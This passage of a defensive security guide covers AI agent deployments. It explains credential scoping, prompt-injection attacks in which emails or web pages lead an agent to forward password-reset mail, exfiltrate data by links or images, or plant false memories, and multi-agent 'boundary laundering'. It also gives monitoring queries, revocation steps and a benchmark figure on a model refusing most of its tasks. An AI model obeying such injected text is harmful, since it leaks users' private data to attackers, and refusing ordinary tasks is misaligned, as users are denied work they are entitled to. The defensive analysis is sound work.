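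These figures hold only if something outside the skill's process enforces the grants. If the owner gave each skill its own key file but ran them all under one account without a sandbox, the weather script could open the other files, and the total would still be 96. The operating system, a container or a broker can enforce the limits, as long as a skill can't change the rules or pose as another skill.

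Skills' written instructions are harder to separate than their scripts. A script can run in its own container, so a broker can identify which skill is calling. But instructions from several skills go into the same model's context, and the model makes the calls. If the weather skill's instructions tell the agent to search the mailbox while the inbox-sorting skill is active, the broker receives a mail request from an agent with permission to read mail and can't trace it to the weather skill.

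One solution is to grant credentials separately for each task. A run that only needs a forecast would load only the weather skill and have no credentials. A run that used both meeting scheduling and the daily summary would have access to the mailbox, calendar and team chat, and instructions from either skill could misuse all three. That makes six pairs of skill and credential when the skills need only four, so the true total for instructions can be higher than 14.

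The owner can also reduce what each credential permits. The options vary by service, but these are typical:

| Credential | Narrower grant | What a hijacked skill could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read-only access for invoice filing | Read all mail, including password-reset links |
| Calendar | Read-only access for the daily summary | See every event |
| Cloud files | Only files the owner selects for document search | Copy those files |
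| Team chat | Permission only to post for release notes | Post false messages |
| Code host | Access to one repository for code review | Copy that repository's code |
| Cloud computing key | A temporary role that can only check server status | Learn which servers exist |
| Search API key | A spending limit | Use up the budget |
| Browser profile | A separate profile logged in only to the travel site | Act as the owner on that site |

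The change to the cloud key would help the most. The mailbox would remain the most dangerous credential, even with read-only access.

### Limits of per-skill grants

Services often don't offer scopes as narrow as the task. If a user asks an agent to reply to one email, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) recommends that the agent's initial access cover only that message, its thread and the reply, but a typical mail token covers the whole mailbox. A broker can enforce some of the narrower limits because each request passes through it. For example, it can allow access to one thread while blocking a search of all mail, though someone has to write and maintain such rules for every service.

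NIST points to a standard called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request permission in more detail than a fixed scope allows. The standard helps only where the service supports it.

Short-lived tokens still require a long-lived credential somewhere. A skill that can read the refresh token can use it to get new 10-minute tokens for months. MCP's rules require authorization servers to replace refresh tokens after each use for public clients (apps that can't reliably keep a secret, such as those on a user's own computer). If the thief and the owner's app both use the same refresh token, the server can detect the repeat and cancel the access, but the thief may already have copied the mail.

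A malicious application can also request a refresh token. Applications describe themselves when they register, so one could claim to need long-lived access, as the Model Context Protocol's guidance on refresh tokens warns. The guidance leaves it to the authorization server's operator to decide whether to apply extra checks before issuing a refresh token.

A broker puts every credential in one place, which makes it an attractive target. The Salesloft Drift breach showed the risk of a hosted service holding tokens for many customers. An owner can avoid that risk by running a broker at home, but must then keep it updated and secure. The broker should run on a separate machine, or at least under a separate account, and never load skills or plugins. The agent shouldn't be able to change the broker's grants.

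Keeping agents' keys in hardware could reduce the damage from a break-in. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes doing this with a separate key scope for each service, much as passkeys work for people. A person would sign a limited mandate for the agent, and the system would link each action to that person and credential. An attacker who controlled the machine couldn't copy the keys, but might still be able to use them while in control.

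Narrow grants can also mean more permission requests. Setting up the example takes 14 decisions, and new tasks may need more. An agent that asks too often can train its owner to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this danger to attacks in which someone sends login prompts to a person's phone until the person approves one to make them stop. It is better to settle routine grants when installing a skill and have the agent ask again only when the skill needs something new.

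When a prompt is necessary, the owner's approval has to lead to a grant from the authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click in the agent's own window isn't sufficient authorization, and that the server should make the final decision. Otherwise, a compromised agent could report an approval that the owner never gave.

Even a perfectly enforced grant can't stop a skill from misusing access it needs. The inbox-sorting skill has to read mail, so a broker would let a hijacked version read mail too. A broker also wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp from sending mail, since that was what postmark-mcp was for.

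## Limiting what a misled agent can do with valid access

Suppose the owner in the example has set up a broker, and the inbox-sorting skill can reach only the mailbox. A stranger then sends an email asking the assistant to forward any password-reset messages to an outside address and delete the originals. If the model complies, the broker allows it, because the agent is approved and its grant covers reading, sending and deleting mail. The attacker can then get into the owner's other accounts without having stolen a credential.

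A narrower token would help only if the assistant could do its job without sending mail. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system, but it doesn't establish which actions are authorised. The danger here comes from the combination of tools the agent has while it reads text from strangers.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent with three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably tell the owner's instructions from a stranger's. The theft fails if any of the three capabilities is missing.

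An email tool can supply all three by itself, because anyone can write to the mailbox. The password-reset message above is based on Willison's example. Listing every way to send data out is also hard, since an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address that contains it, or by giving the user a link to click.

Willison distrusts products that claim to block 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give the attacker a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also adapt to the defence. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers tuned their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. In the originally reported results, attacks on most of those defences had almost never succeeded.

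Vendors can fix specific leaks in their own products, but someone who installs 12 skills from different publishers is running a combination that no vendor has tested.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

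- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A session here means work done in a single context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no private data. The developer could remove C by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal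 systems.

Property C is broader than the third part of Willison's trifecta because it includes changes such as deleting a file, even if no data leaves. Willison welcomed this addition but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of A and C "safe". He pointed out that an agent with untrustworthy input and the power to change things can do harm without access to any private data. For instance, a malicious web page could cause a travel-booking agent to book the wrong flight.

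Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and doesn't claim that it prevents an agent's own mistakes, but the rule can limit some of them. Okta's agent typed its passwords into a web form without any malicious instruction, which it couldn't have done without access to them.

### Which combinations to break up

The original assistant has all three properties whichever skill it is using. These combinations need attention first:

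| Tools the agent has together | What a stranger's text could make it do | How to break the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and sending mail | Forward private messages | Let the agent write drafts that the owner sends |
| Web research and a logged-in browser | Copy account details into a form on another site | Do research in a browser with no logins |
| Document search and calendar invitations | Put a document's contents in an invitation to an outsider | Allow only guests the owner has approved |
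| Code review and access to every repository | Copy private code into a public comment | Review outsiders' code with access to that repository only |

The last row resembles a real flaw that Willison describes in GitHub's MCP server. The server could read public issues written by strangers, access private repositories and create pull requests, so one tool connection gave an agent all three parts of the trifecta.

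Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to remove, because the agent stays useful without it. OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, which limits outbound requests using fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Lockdown Mode doesn't stop malicious text from affecting ChatGPT's answers.

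Blocking the ways an agent can send data out takes care, because actions that seem harmless can still leak it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and those messages could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could send data to an attacker. Anthropic restricted which web addresses Claude could open, but Claude could still follow links on pages it had fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out a user's name by following them. Anthropic has since closed that route.

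If the owner in the example chooses to have the agent only draft emails, the agent's mail tool should have no send function, and the owner's mail program shouldn't load outside images automatically.

### Three agents and 32 pairs

Splitting the assistant limits both a thief's script and a misled model. The owner could give each of three agents four skills:

| Agent | Skills | Credentials | Pairs |
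|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Inbox sorting, meeting scheduling, invoice filing, document search | Mailbox, calendar, cloud files | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Team | Daily summary, code review, release notes, server check | Team chat, code host, cloud computing key | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Outside | Web research, travel booking, PDF forms, weather | Search API key, browser profile | 4 × 2 = 8 |

There are now 32 skill-credential pairs, compared with 96 for a single agent. The earlier three-way split had 37, partly because two of its agents held the team chat credential. One bad skill now reaches at most three credentials instead of eight. With the same assumed 1% yearly risk per skill, the yearly chance that skills expose a particular credential falls from 11.4% to 3.9%, and the expected number of credentials exposed per year falls from about 0.91 to 0.32. The agents still need separate Gateways and operating-system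 accounts.

The calculation holds only if no skill needs credentials from two groups. The daily summary does, because it reads the calendar and posts in the team chat. To keep the groups separate, the owner would have to limit it to summarizing the chat. Giving the team agent access to the calendar as well would raise the total to 36 pairs and let a bad skill in that agent reach four credentials.

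An agent with a low count can still violate the Rule of Two. The office agent reads strangers' mail, holds private files and can send messages, so it needs the draft-only restriction. The team agent avoids property A only if outsiders can't post in the chat or submit code. The outside agent reads any web page, so it needs the owner's approval for each purchase and the browser profile logged in only to the travel site.

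An unreviewed skill also counts as untrustworthy input, so installing one would give the team agent property A even if everyone in the chat were trustworthy.

### How memory and messages undo the split

Suppose the three agents share a folder of notes. Instructions on a web page lead the outside agent to save a note saying that the company's accountant has a new email address. A week later, the office agent reads the note and sends the month's invoices to that address. Both agents used only credentials they were meant to have, but a stranger's text reached an agent that had private data and could send it.

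Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) treats persistent memory as a fourth capability that makes the trifecta worse. An attacker can plant several harmless-looking fragments in an agent's memory at different times, and the agent may combine them later. When the article appeared in January, OpenClaw stored text from web pages, users and skills in the same way, without recording how much to trust each source. MITRE listed the same weakness and recommended protecting agents' memory and separating their components.

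Messages between agents can cause the same problem. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a system where one agent read a database, a second sent notifications and a third coordinated the two. They built each agent so that text returned by its tools couldn't change its plan. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but a database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

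The first two agents, which read the data and coordinated the task, kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent messaged Julie and also sent the email. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

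The owner can reduce this risk by giving each agent its own memory and limiting what the agents pass to one another. For example, the outside agent could pass a flight's date and price in fields that accept only a date and a number. The values might be false, but they couldn't contain an instruction. A chat channel that two agents both read would let instructions pass between them again.

### Actions that need a person's approval

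ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to rank an agent's actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to undo. The operator, not the agent, should then decide which actions need approval, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting important records. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

For the assistant in the example, a short list would cover most of the serious harm:

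| Action | What the owner needs to see |
|---|---|
| Sending a message to someone outside the company | Full address, complete text and every attachment |
| Sharing a file with an outsider | The file, the recipient and whether they can change it |
| Buying travel | Traveller, dates, total price and refund terms |
| Changing code or its visibility | The exact change and who will be able to see the repository |
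| Changing a server or cloud account | The resource, the change and how to undo it |
| Changing the agent's memory, schedule or settings | The exact new text and where it came from |

The runtime should build the approval prompt from the actual tool call, not from the model's description of it. A misled model might describe an email as "sending the invoice to the accountant" when the address belongs to an attacker. Showing what the agent read just before the request also helps. An owner who sees that a new bank account number came from an unknown sender has a reason to phone the supplier.

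Reading the calendar, fetching a forecast and saving a draft don't need approval.

### Why frequent prompts lose their value

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the habit of approving prompts without reading them "approval fatigue". When Anthropic was later deciding whether to replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check, it found that users approve 97% of them (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

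Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a normal permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so having a tired reviewer check everything it allowed would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

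The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the projects' owners would. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agents work longer without interruption. But low stakes alone don't explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because both figures come from the same study under the same conditions.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch attacks, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The owner in the example could review the day's drafts together instead of answering a prompt for each one.

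Automated checks can handle more of the routine decisions, but they have limits too. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. The company's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% without auto mode, so most of the protection in that test came from the models themselves. The testers had also tuned the attacks to an older model. Apollo Research separately tested auto mode's check with synthetic attacks designed to find weaknesses, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic improved it.

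Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent evidence. Willison suggests one attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with another tool before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the other tool steals data. The setup guide in the Paperclip look-alikes used a similar trick.

### Separating instructions from data

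A more thorough approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In a design called CaMeL, one model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before each tool call.

To file invoices, for example, the first model writes a program that finds messages with invoices attached, uses the second model to extract each supplier's name, and saves the files in matching folders. If an invoice contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, only the second model reads it, and the program has no step for sending mail. The attacker might still get the file saved under the wrong name. If the task did include sending mail, a rule could block mail to any address that came from an untrusted message.

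How much these defences reduce an agent's performance and efficiency depends heavily on the model and the tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. For RTBAS, a different design, the reported loss was about 2%. Narisetty and colleagues warn that these results come from fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of test that had made earlier defences look strong.

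Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the cost of extending CaMeL to several agents. To prevent boundary laundering, their version sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the values. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each model completed:

| Model | No separation | Separation within each agent | Separation between agents too |
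|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

Averaged over five models, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with separation inside each agent, and to zero with the separate channels. But no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without the defence, so on this benchmark the defence reduced the number of tasks it completed by almost a quarter with no measured security gain. A determined attacker might succeed more often than the benchmark's fixed attacks. The figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks, because the model refused the other 52.

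Most of the failures came from having to write the program before seeing the data. That works for invoice filing, but not if the owner asks the assistant to "deal with whatever came in today". Existing tests include few tasks of the second kind. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, required an agent to change its plan along the way. It introduced 60 tasks that all require such changes, and defences that relied on an initial plan were much less useful on them. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of these 60 tasks with any model tested. No attack succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks.

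A model that could separate instructions from data by itself would avoid this drawback. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this separation as an open research problem, including how to define it precisely.

For now, these designs are mainly useful to people who build agents, because an owner can't add them to an existing assistant by changing a setting. They also protect better against a malicious email than against a malicious skill. CaMeL's planning model relies on the user's request and the tool descriptions being trustworthy. If a developer included a skill's instructions among those trusted inputs, a hijacked skill could insert the attack into the plan from the start.

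## Detecting a compromise and revoking access

When a hijacked skill forwards an invoice to an attacker, the mail provider records a normal request with a valid token, from an assistant that sends mail every day. Two-factor authentication doesn't interrupt the request.

The programs an attack runs may be legitimate too. Chandran and Kavitha's *How Malicious Plugins Transform AI Agents Into Insider Threats* describes a theft at a company where a coding agent ran commands without asking for approval. A skill posing as a routine approval workflow had the agent decrypt passwords saved in one browser, then those in another a few minutes later. Every program that ran was genuine and carried its vendor's signature, so checks for unknown software found nothing. The company's security software raised an alert only because of what the programs did with the browsers' password files.

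A thief may also wait before using a stolen token. In *The Bot that Never Was, Part 2 (Miasma worm)*, Florescu (2026) describes rebuilding two computers from scratch in mid-May. On June 3, an attacker used a GitHub token created in January to plant malware in Florescu's repositories. The attacker worked from a rented cloud server, so Florescu's computers had no record of the attack. GitHub's logs recorded the token and the server's address.

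### Signs of a compromise and where to find them

An owner needs records from both the agent's machine and the outside services:

| Sign | Where it shows | What would be suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| New OAuth grant | The service's list of connected apps and its security log | An app nobody remembers approving, or new permissions for an old one |
| Changed memory, schedule or settings | A comparison of the agent's files and scheduled jobs with an earlier copy | A new standing instruction, trusted source or permanently approved tool |
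| Unusual destination | Proxy, router or firewall log | A connection that no installed skill needs |
| Shell or download tool started by the runtime | Process records from security software | No current task needs it |
| Access to a credential store | Alerts from security software, sometimes the transcript | A skill's script opens key files or saved passwords |
| New keys, users or repositories | Audit log of the code host or cloud account | Nobody at the company created them |
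| A valid credential in use elsewhere | The service's activity log | An unfamiliar address, or activity while the agent was off |

Activity while the agent was off is one of the clearest signs, because the agent can't have made those calls itself.

Most personal computers don't keep a searchable record of every program that starts, so an owner without security software has to rely on the other sources. OpenClaw's transcripts show which tools the model called but not everything a script did afterwards. They are still useful for finding the cause, and Chandran and Kavitha recommend collecting prompts and session logs to work out whether an action came from the user, a skill or injected text.

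Names and dates in a service's records can be false. In Florescu's repositories, the attacker made some of the malicious changes under Florescu's name and backdated one to 2023. Florescu found them by searching every branch for the malicious file instead of looking for an unfamiliar author.

### Microsoft's hunting queries

Microsoft published a set of queries, each covering the past 30 days of records, for companies that use its threat-detection product, Defender XDR. Suppose an employee installed the malicious weather skill on a company machine, and the skill's script ran a download tool and sent out a stolen token.

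One query finds skill installations by searching for commands that contain "clawhub install". It extracts each skill's name and lists the skills found on the fewest machines first. An analyst can then compare the names with an approved list to spot look-alikes. The query needs an update to cover OpenClaw's `openclaw skills install` command, which it currently misses.

Another Microsoft query finds shells and download tools, such as PowerShell and curl, that the runtime started. Agents often use a shell for ordinary work, so most results will be harmless. Microsoft advises analysts to look first at cases where the new process touches credential stores, installs packages or contacts unusual destinations. The query looks for OpenClaw's name only in the file name of the program that started the shell. OpenClaw runs on Node.js, so that program may appear as `node`, and the query would miss it.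 An analyst can also search the program's command line, as another of Microsoft's queries does.

A third query could reveal a new app that the attacker used the token to approve. The query lists high-privilege OAuth apps with their publishers, permissions and number of users. It works only if the company has turned on the App Governance feature, and it leaves out apps with lower privileges, which may still be able to read private data.

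Microsoft also has a query that finds network ports the agent has opened, which could let outsiders connect to it. If a port is reachable from places it shouldn't be, Microsoft advises isolating the machine and replacing the credentials the agent uses.

Attackers can get tokens from legitimate command-line tools too. In August 2026, Microsoft published queries for detecting a worm that had spread through more than 400 npm packages. One query looks for commands such as `gh auth token`, which prints the token stored by GitHub's command-line tool. Developers also run this command in their normal work, so the query checks whether the program that ran it matches the malware's behaviour.

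Chandran and Kavitha's rules combine similar clues. One reports any access to a browser's password store within seven days of a change to a skill's folder. Another is meant to catch scripts reading that store, but as published it searches only for modified or renamed files, so it would miss a script that only reads the store. They advise running the rules in report-only mode first, to learn what agents normally do.

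### The response in order

Suppose the owner in the example finds an unknown application connected to the mailbox. GitHub advises treating a warning as real if there is no quick way to rule it out. The owner should then take these steps:

1. Disconnect the agent's machine from the network, but leave it switched on.
2. Preserve the evidence, then stop the runtime.
3. Revoke the credentials from a clean device.
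4. Rebuild the machine.
5. Reconnect the accounts one at a time.

Revoking stolen credentials first can trigger some malware to do more damage. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, explains that the August npm worm could install a monitor that tested a stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token, the monitor ran a command supplied by the attacker. In a version from May, that command deleted the user's home folder, according to Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*.

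A disconnected machine gets no response from GitHub, so the monitor doesn't react. The owner should unplug the cable and turn off Wi-Fi, or disconnect the virtual machine's network adapter. Blocking traffic at a proxy may be less safe, because the monitor could treat the proxy's error message as a rejection from GitHub. Marinho recommends removing the monitor before revoking anything. If the owner plans to wipe the machine anyway, they can revoke the token from another device while the infected machine stays offline.

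A company also has to stop employees from acting on their own. Before checking its computers for the May worm, Infinum told its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop processes. It then scanned all the machines centrally and found none infected.

The owner should spend only minutes preserving evidence, because a thief with a copied token can keep using it in the meantime. On a virtual machine, a snapshot that includes memory captures most of what an investigator needs. On a physical computer, the owner should copy the skills, settings, transcripts and logs to an external drive. OpenClaw's *Incident response* gives `/tmp/openclaw` as the default location for Gateway logs, and many systems empty `/tmp` when they restart, so a restart can erase those logs. An OpenClaw backup can't fully replace the copy on the external drive, because it leaves out some logs and older transcript files.

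Nobody should open the copied files with an agent. The August worm added a start-up command to `.claude/settings.json` in infected repositories, so opening one of those folders in Claude Code could run the malware again. The copied files may also contain working credentials, so they should stay offline.

The third step needs a device that the agent has never used, such as the owner's phone. If the owner changed a password on the infected machine, the malware could copy the new one. A laptop that syncs its browser with the agent's profile isn't safe either.

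The owner can rebuild the machine after collecting the evidence and revoking the credentials. Marinho recommends rebuilding, rather than cleaning, any host where the malware definitely ran, because a list of known malicious files may be incomplete. Rebuilding a dedicated virtual machine means deleting it and starting from a fresh image, while rebuilding the original laptop, where the assistant had no sandbox, means wiping the whole computer.

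The owner can then reinstall the approved versions of all the skills except the suspect one and run `openclaw security audit --deep`. Each account should get a new credential with only the access it needs. Reconnecting the accounts one at a time makes it easier to trace any further suspicious activity to its source.

### Which credentials to revoke first

The owner should start with the mailbox and the identity provider account, which is used to sign in to other services. Many people use one Google or Microsoft account for both. If the owner started with the cloud files instead, an attacker who still controlled the mailbox could reset the storage password and get back in.

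A sensible order for the eight credentials is:

1. Mailbox
2. Browser profile, starting with the domain registrar
3. Cloud computing key
4. Code host
5. Cloud files
6. Team chat
7. Calendar
8. Search API key

The registrar account comes early because someone who controls it can redirect the company's email, whatever the mailbox password is. The owner should check the domain's mail records as soon as they have secured the mailbox. The cloud key is next because an attacker can use it to create more keys. The calendar and search key come last because they are the least likely to give access to other accounts.

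An attack in progress can change the order in which credentials should be revoked. Marinho puts the npm publishing token first because the worm was using such tokens to infect more packages. If servers are disappearing from the cloud account, the cloud key should be revoked first. Two people can revoke different credentials at the same time.

The owner also has to replace the Gateway's token and the model provider's key, which aren't among the eight. OpenClaw's incident guide covers both, but not keys that other programs store, such as the one in `~/.aws/credentials`.

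### What ends access for each credential

| Credential | What ends access | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Remove the app, change the password and sign out all sessions | Forwarding rules, app passwords, a changed recovery address |
| Browser profile | Sign out all sessions on each of the three sites, then change the passwords | API keys or new users created during a session |
| Cloud computing key | Deactivate and delete the key | Other keys and users, temporary credentials already issued |
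| Code host | Delete the token, or remove the app's authorization if an app created it | SSH keys, deploy keys and webhooks |
| Cloud files | Remove the app | Sharing links, copies in other accounts |
| Team chat | Replace the bot token or uninstall the app | Other apps or webhooks the attacker added |
| Calendar | Remove the app | Calendars shared with an outside address |
| Search API key | Delete the key | Other keys on the same account |

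Changing or revoking one credential often leaves others working because services keep separate records for passwords, sessions, OAuth grants and keys. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing a password revokes the tokens of most apps that can access the user's mail. It doesn't affect app passwords, programs built with Google's Apps Script, or tokens that cover only the calendar or files. If the owner kept mail, calendar and files at Google, a new password could cut off the assistant's mailbox access but leave its calendar and file connections working. Removing an app from the Google account immediately invalidates all of that app's tokens, according to Nango's *Google OAuth invalid grant*.

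Revoking a refresh token stops an app from getting new access tokens, but an existing access token may keep working until it expires. Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default. According to Microsoft, they can last up to 28 hours in apps that support continuous access evaluation, but they end early if an administrator revokes access. Microsoft also says its identity service, Entra ID, can't directly end a session cookie issued by another application. If the owner used a Microsoft account to sign in to the accounting site, they would still have to sign out of that site separately.

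Florescu ran into a similar problem with GitHub. Each time someone logs in to GitHub's command-line tool, GitHub can issue another token under the same authorization. Florescu had replaced individual tokens but never removed the authorization, so the stolen token kept working. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* confirms that removing an app's authorization revokes every token under it. People can also revoke all their GitHub credentials at once from their account settings.

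In a company, the effect of revoking a token can depend on who revokes it. According to GitHub, if an organization's owner revokes a member's fine-grained token, any SSH keys created with that token keep working. Since August, GitHub has let enterprise administrators revoke a single type of credential, such as all SSH keys, without revoking the others (GitHub, *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, 2026).

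Someone locked out of an account may still be able to revoke a token. GitHub (2026) accepts revocation requests for most token types from anyone who has the token, and doesn't require a login. GitHub can't restore a revoked token.

The owner should confirm that each revocation worked. Florescu recalls trying to revoke the tool's authorization on a day when GitHub was showing errors, but GitHub's records contained no such revocation. A successful revocation may appear in GitHub's security log as `oauth_authorization.destroy`. The owner can also try the old credential. A revoked Google token should produce an HTTP 400 or 401 error, according to Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*. A 400 can have other causes, so the owner should read the full message. The owner shouldn't reconnect the infected machine to run this test.

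### What survives a clean-up

Access that the attacker created can keep working after all eight original credentials are revoked. On GitHub, the owner should look for new deploy keys, webhooks, connected apps, workflow files and self-hosted runners, which are machines that run a project's automated jobs. The owner should also check the cloud account for unfamiliar users, keys and roles.

Planted memories can carry the attack into a new installation, so ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* recommends reading files such as `MEMORY.md` by hand. If the workspace is in a Git repository, the owner can compare the current files with a version from before the compromised skill was installed. They should look for lines about whom to trust, where to send files or which checks to skip.

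Old transcripts may contain passwords and keys. Deleting the transcripts from the new machine leaves copies in backups and the evidence snapshot, so the owner should revoke any key a transcript contains, even if it isn't one of the eight.

Malicious code can also stay in repositories that people thought they had cleaned. The attacker had infected a second branch in each of Florescu's five affected repositories, and another repository under a separate organization. After Florescu removed the malicious commits from every branch, anyone who had their identifiers could still access them through GitHub's network of forks, so Florescu asked GitHub to delete them completely. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* found that most of the infected repositories were still distributing the malware after the best-known victims had cleaned up.

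Copies of a malicious skill can also remain in forks, sometimes under another name. Before installing a replacement, the owner should compare its files with those of the malicious version, since a new name or publisher doesn't prove the code is different.

### The risk in restoring a full backup

Restoring a full backup of `~/.openclaw` is the quickest way to get an assistant running again, but it could also restore the attacker's access. According to OpenClaw's *Backup*, a full archive includes settings, chat and model logins, and the databases that hold transcripts. It also includes most of the agent's browser profile and, by default, older copies of databases saved before upgrades. A backup made after the compromise may also bring back scheduled jobs that the attacker added.

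Even a backup from before the attack contains credentials. Any tokens the owner revoked won't work, but if they missed one, restoring the backup would copy a token the attacker may already have onto the new machine. Microsoft warns that a full backup may be inappropriate when someone suspects its credentials have leaked.

The workspace-only backup described earlier is safer if it was made before the skill turned malicious. A skill can turn malicious after it is installed, as the Paperclip look-alikes did for people who installed them in early July. OpenClaw extracts archives into a new folder, never over the live installation, so the owner can read the files first and copy only the ones they need.

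Scheduled backups to a remote Git repository leave out credentials by default, so after restoring one, the owner has to pair devices and log in to providers again. This is useful after a compromise because those accounts should get new credentials anyway. Remote archives of the full installation contain credentials, and OpenClaw keeps every archive unless the owner sets a limit. If the owner saves a local copy, it isn't encrypted, even when the remote storage is.

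### A one-hour revocation drill

The owner can practise revoking access before a compromise happens. The drill permanently revokes the eight credentials, so it also serves as a regular key replacement. It requires a quiet hour, a warning to colleagues, and a clean device with a copy of the inventory.

1. On the agent's machine, make one harmless request with each credential, such as listing a calendar event. For the browser profile, open all three sites. Everything should work.
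2. Disconnect that machine and start a timer.
3. Using only the clean device, revoke all eight credentials in the order above. Write down the time after each one.
4. Reconnect the machine and repeat the requests every few minutes until they all fail. This is safe only because the drill involves no malware.
5. Write down when the last credential stopped working, then create replacements with narrower access.

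The browser profile is logged in to three sites, so the owner has ten places to visit and an average of six minutes for each. The time in step 5 matters more than the time in step 3. If the owner revokes the mailbox's refresh token after 10 minutes, an hour-long access token could keep working until minute 70, and the owner would fail the drill despite working quickly.

| What goes wrong | What it shows | What to change |
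|---|---|---|
| The owner can't log in from the clean device | The password or second factor is only on the agent's machine | Keep recovery codes somewhere the agent can't reach |
| A login code goes to the mailbox the owner has just locked | Recovery depends on a compromised account | Use a phone, security key or separate recovery mailbox |
| The owner can't find a credential's revocation page | The inventory is incomplete | Add a direct link and test it |
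| An old credential still works | The owner revoked the wrong thing, or the service lets access tokens expire by themselves | Remove the whole authorization, and record any delay |
| Another program stops working | It shared a credential with the agent | Give each program its own |
| Only one person has the necessary rights | The company depends on that person being available | Give a second person administrator access |

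The last problem can occur even when the right person is available. GitHub's automated systems suspended Florescu's account during the attack, and Florescu couldn't remove the malware for about four days. A second administrator on the company's repositories could have kept working.

If the hour runs out before the owner has revoked every credential, the harm depends on which ones still work. An attacker with a working search key might add to the bill, but one who can still read the mailbox could get back into accounts the owner has already secured.
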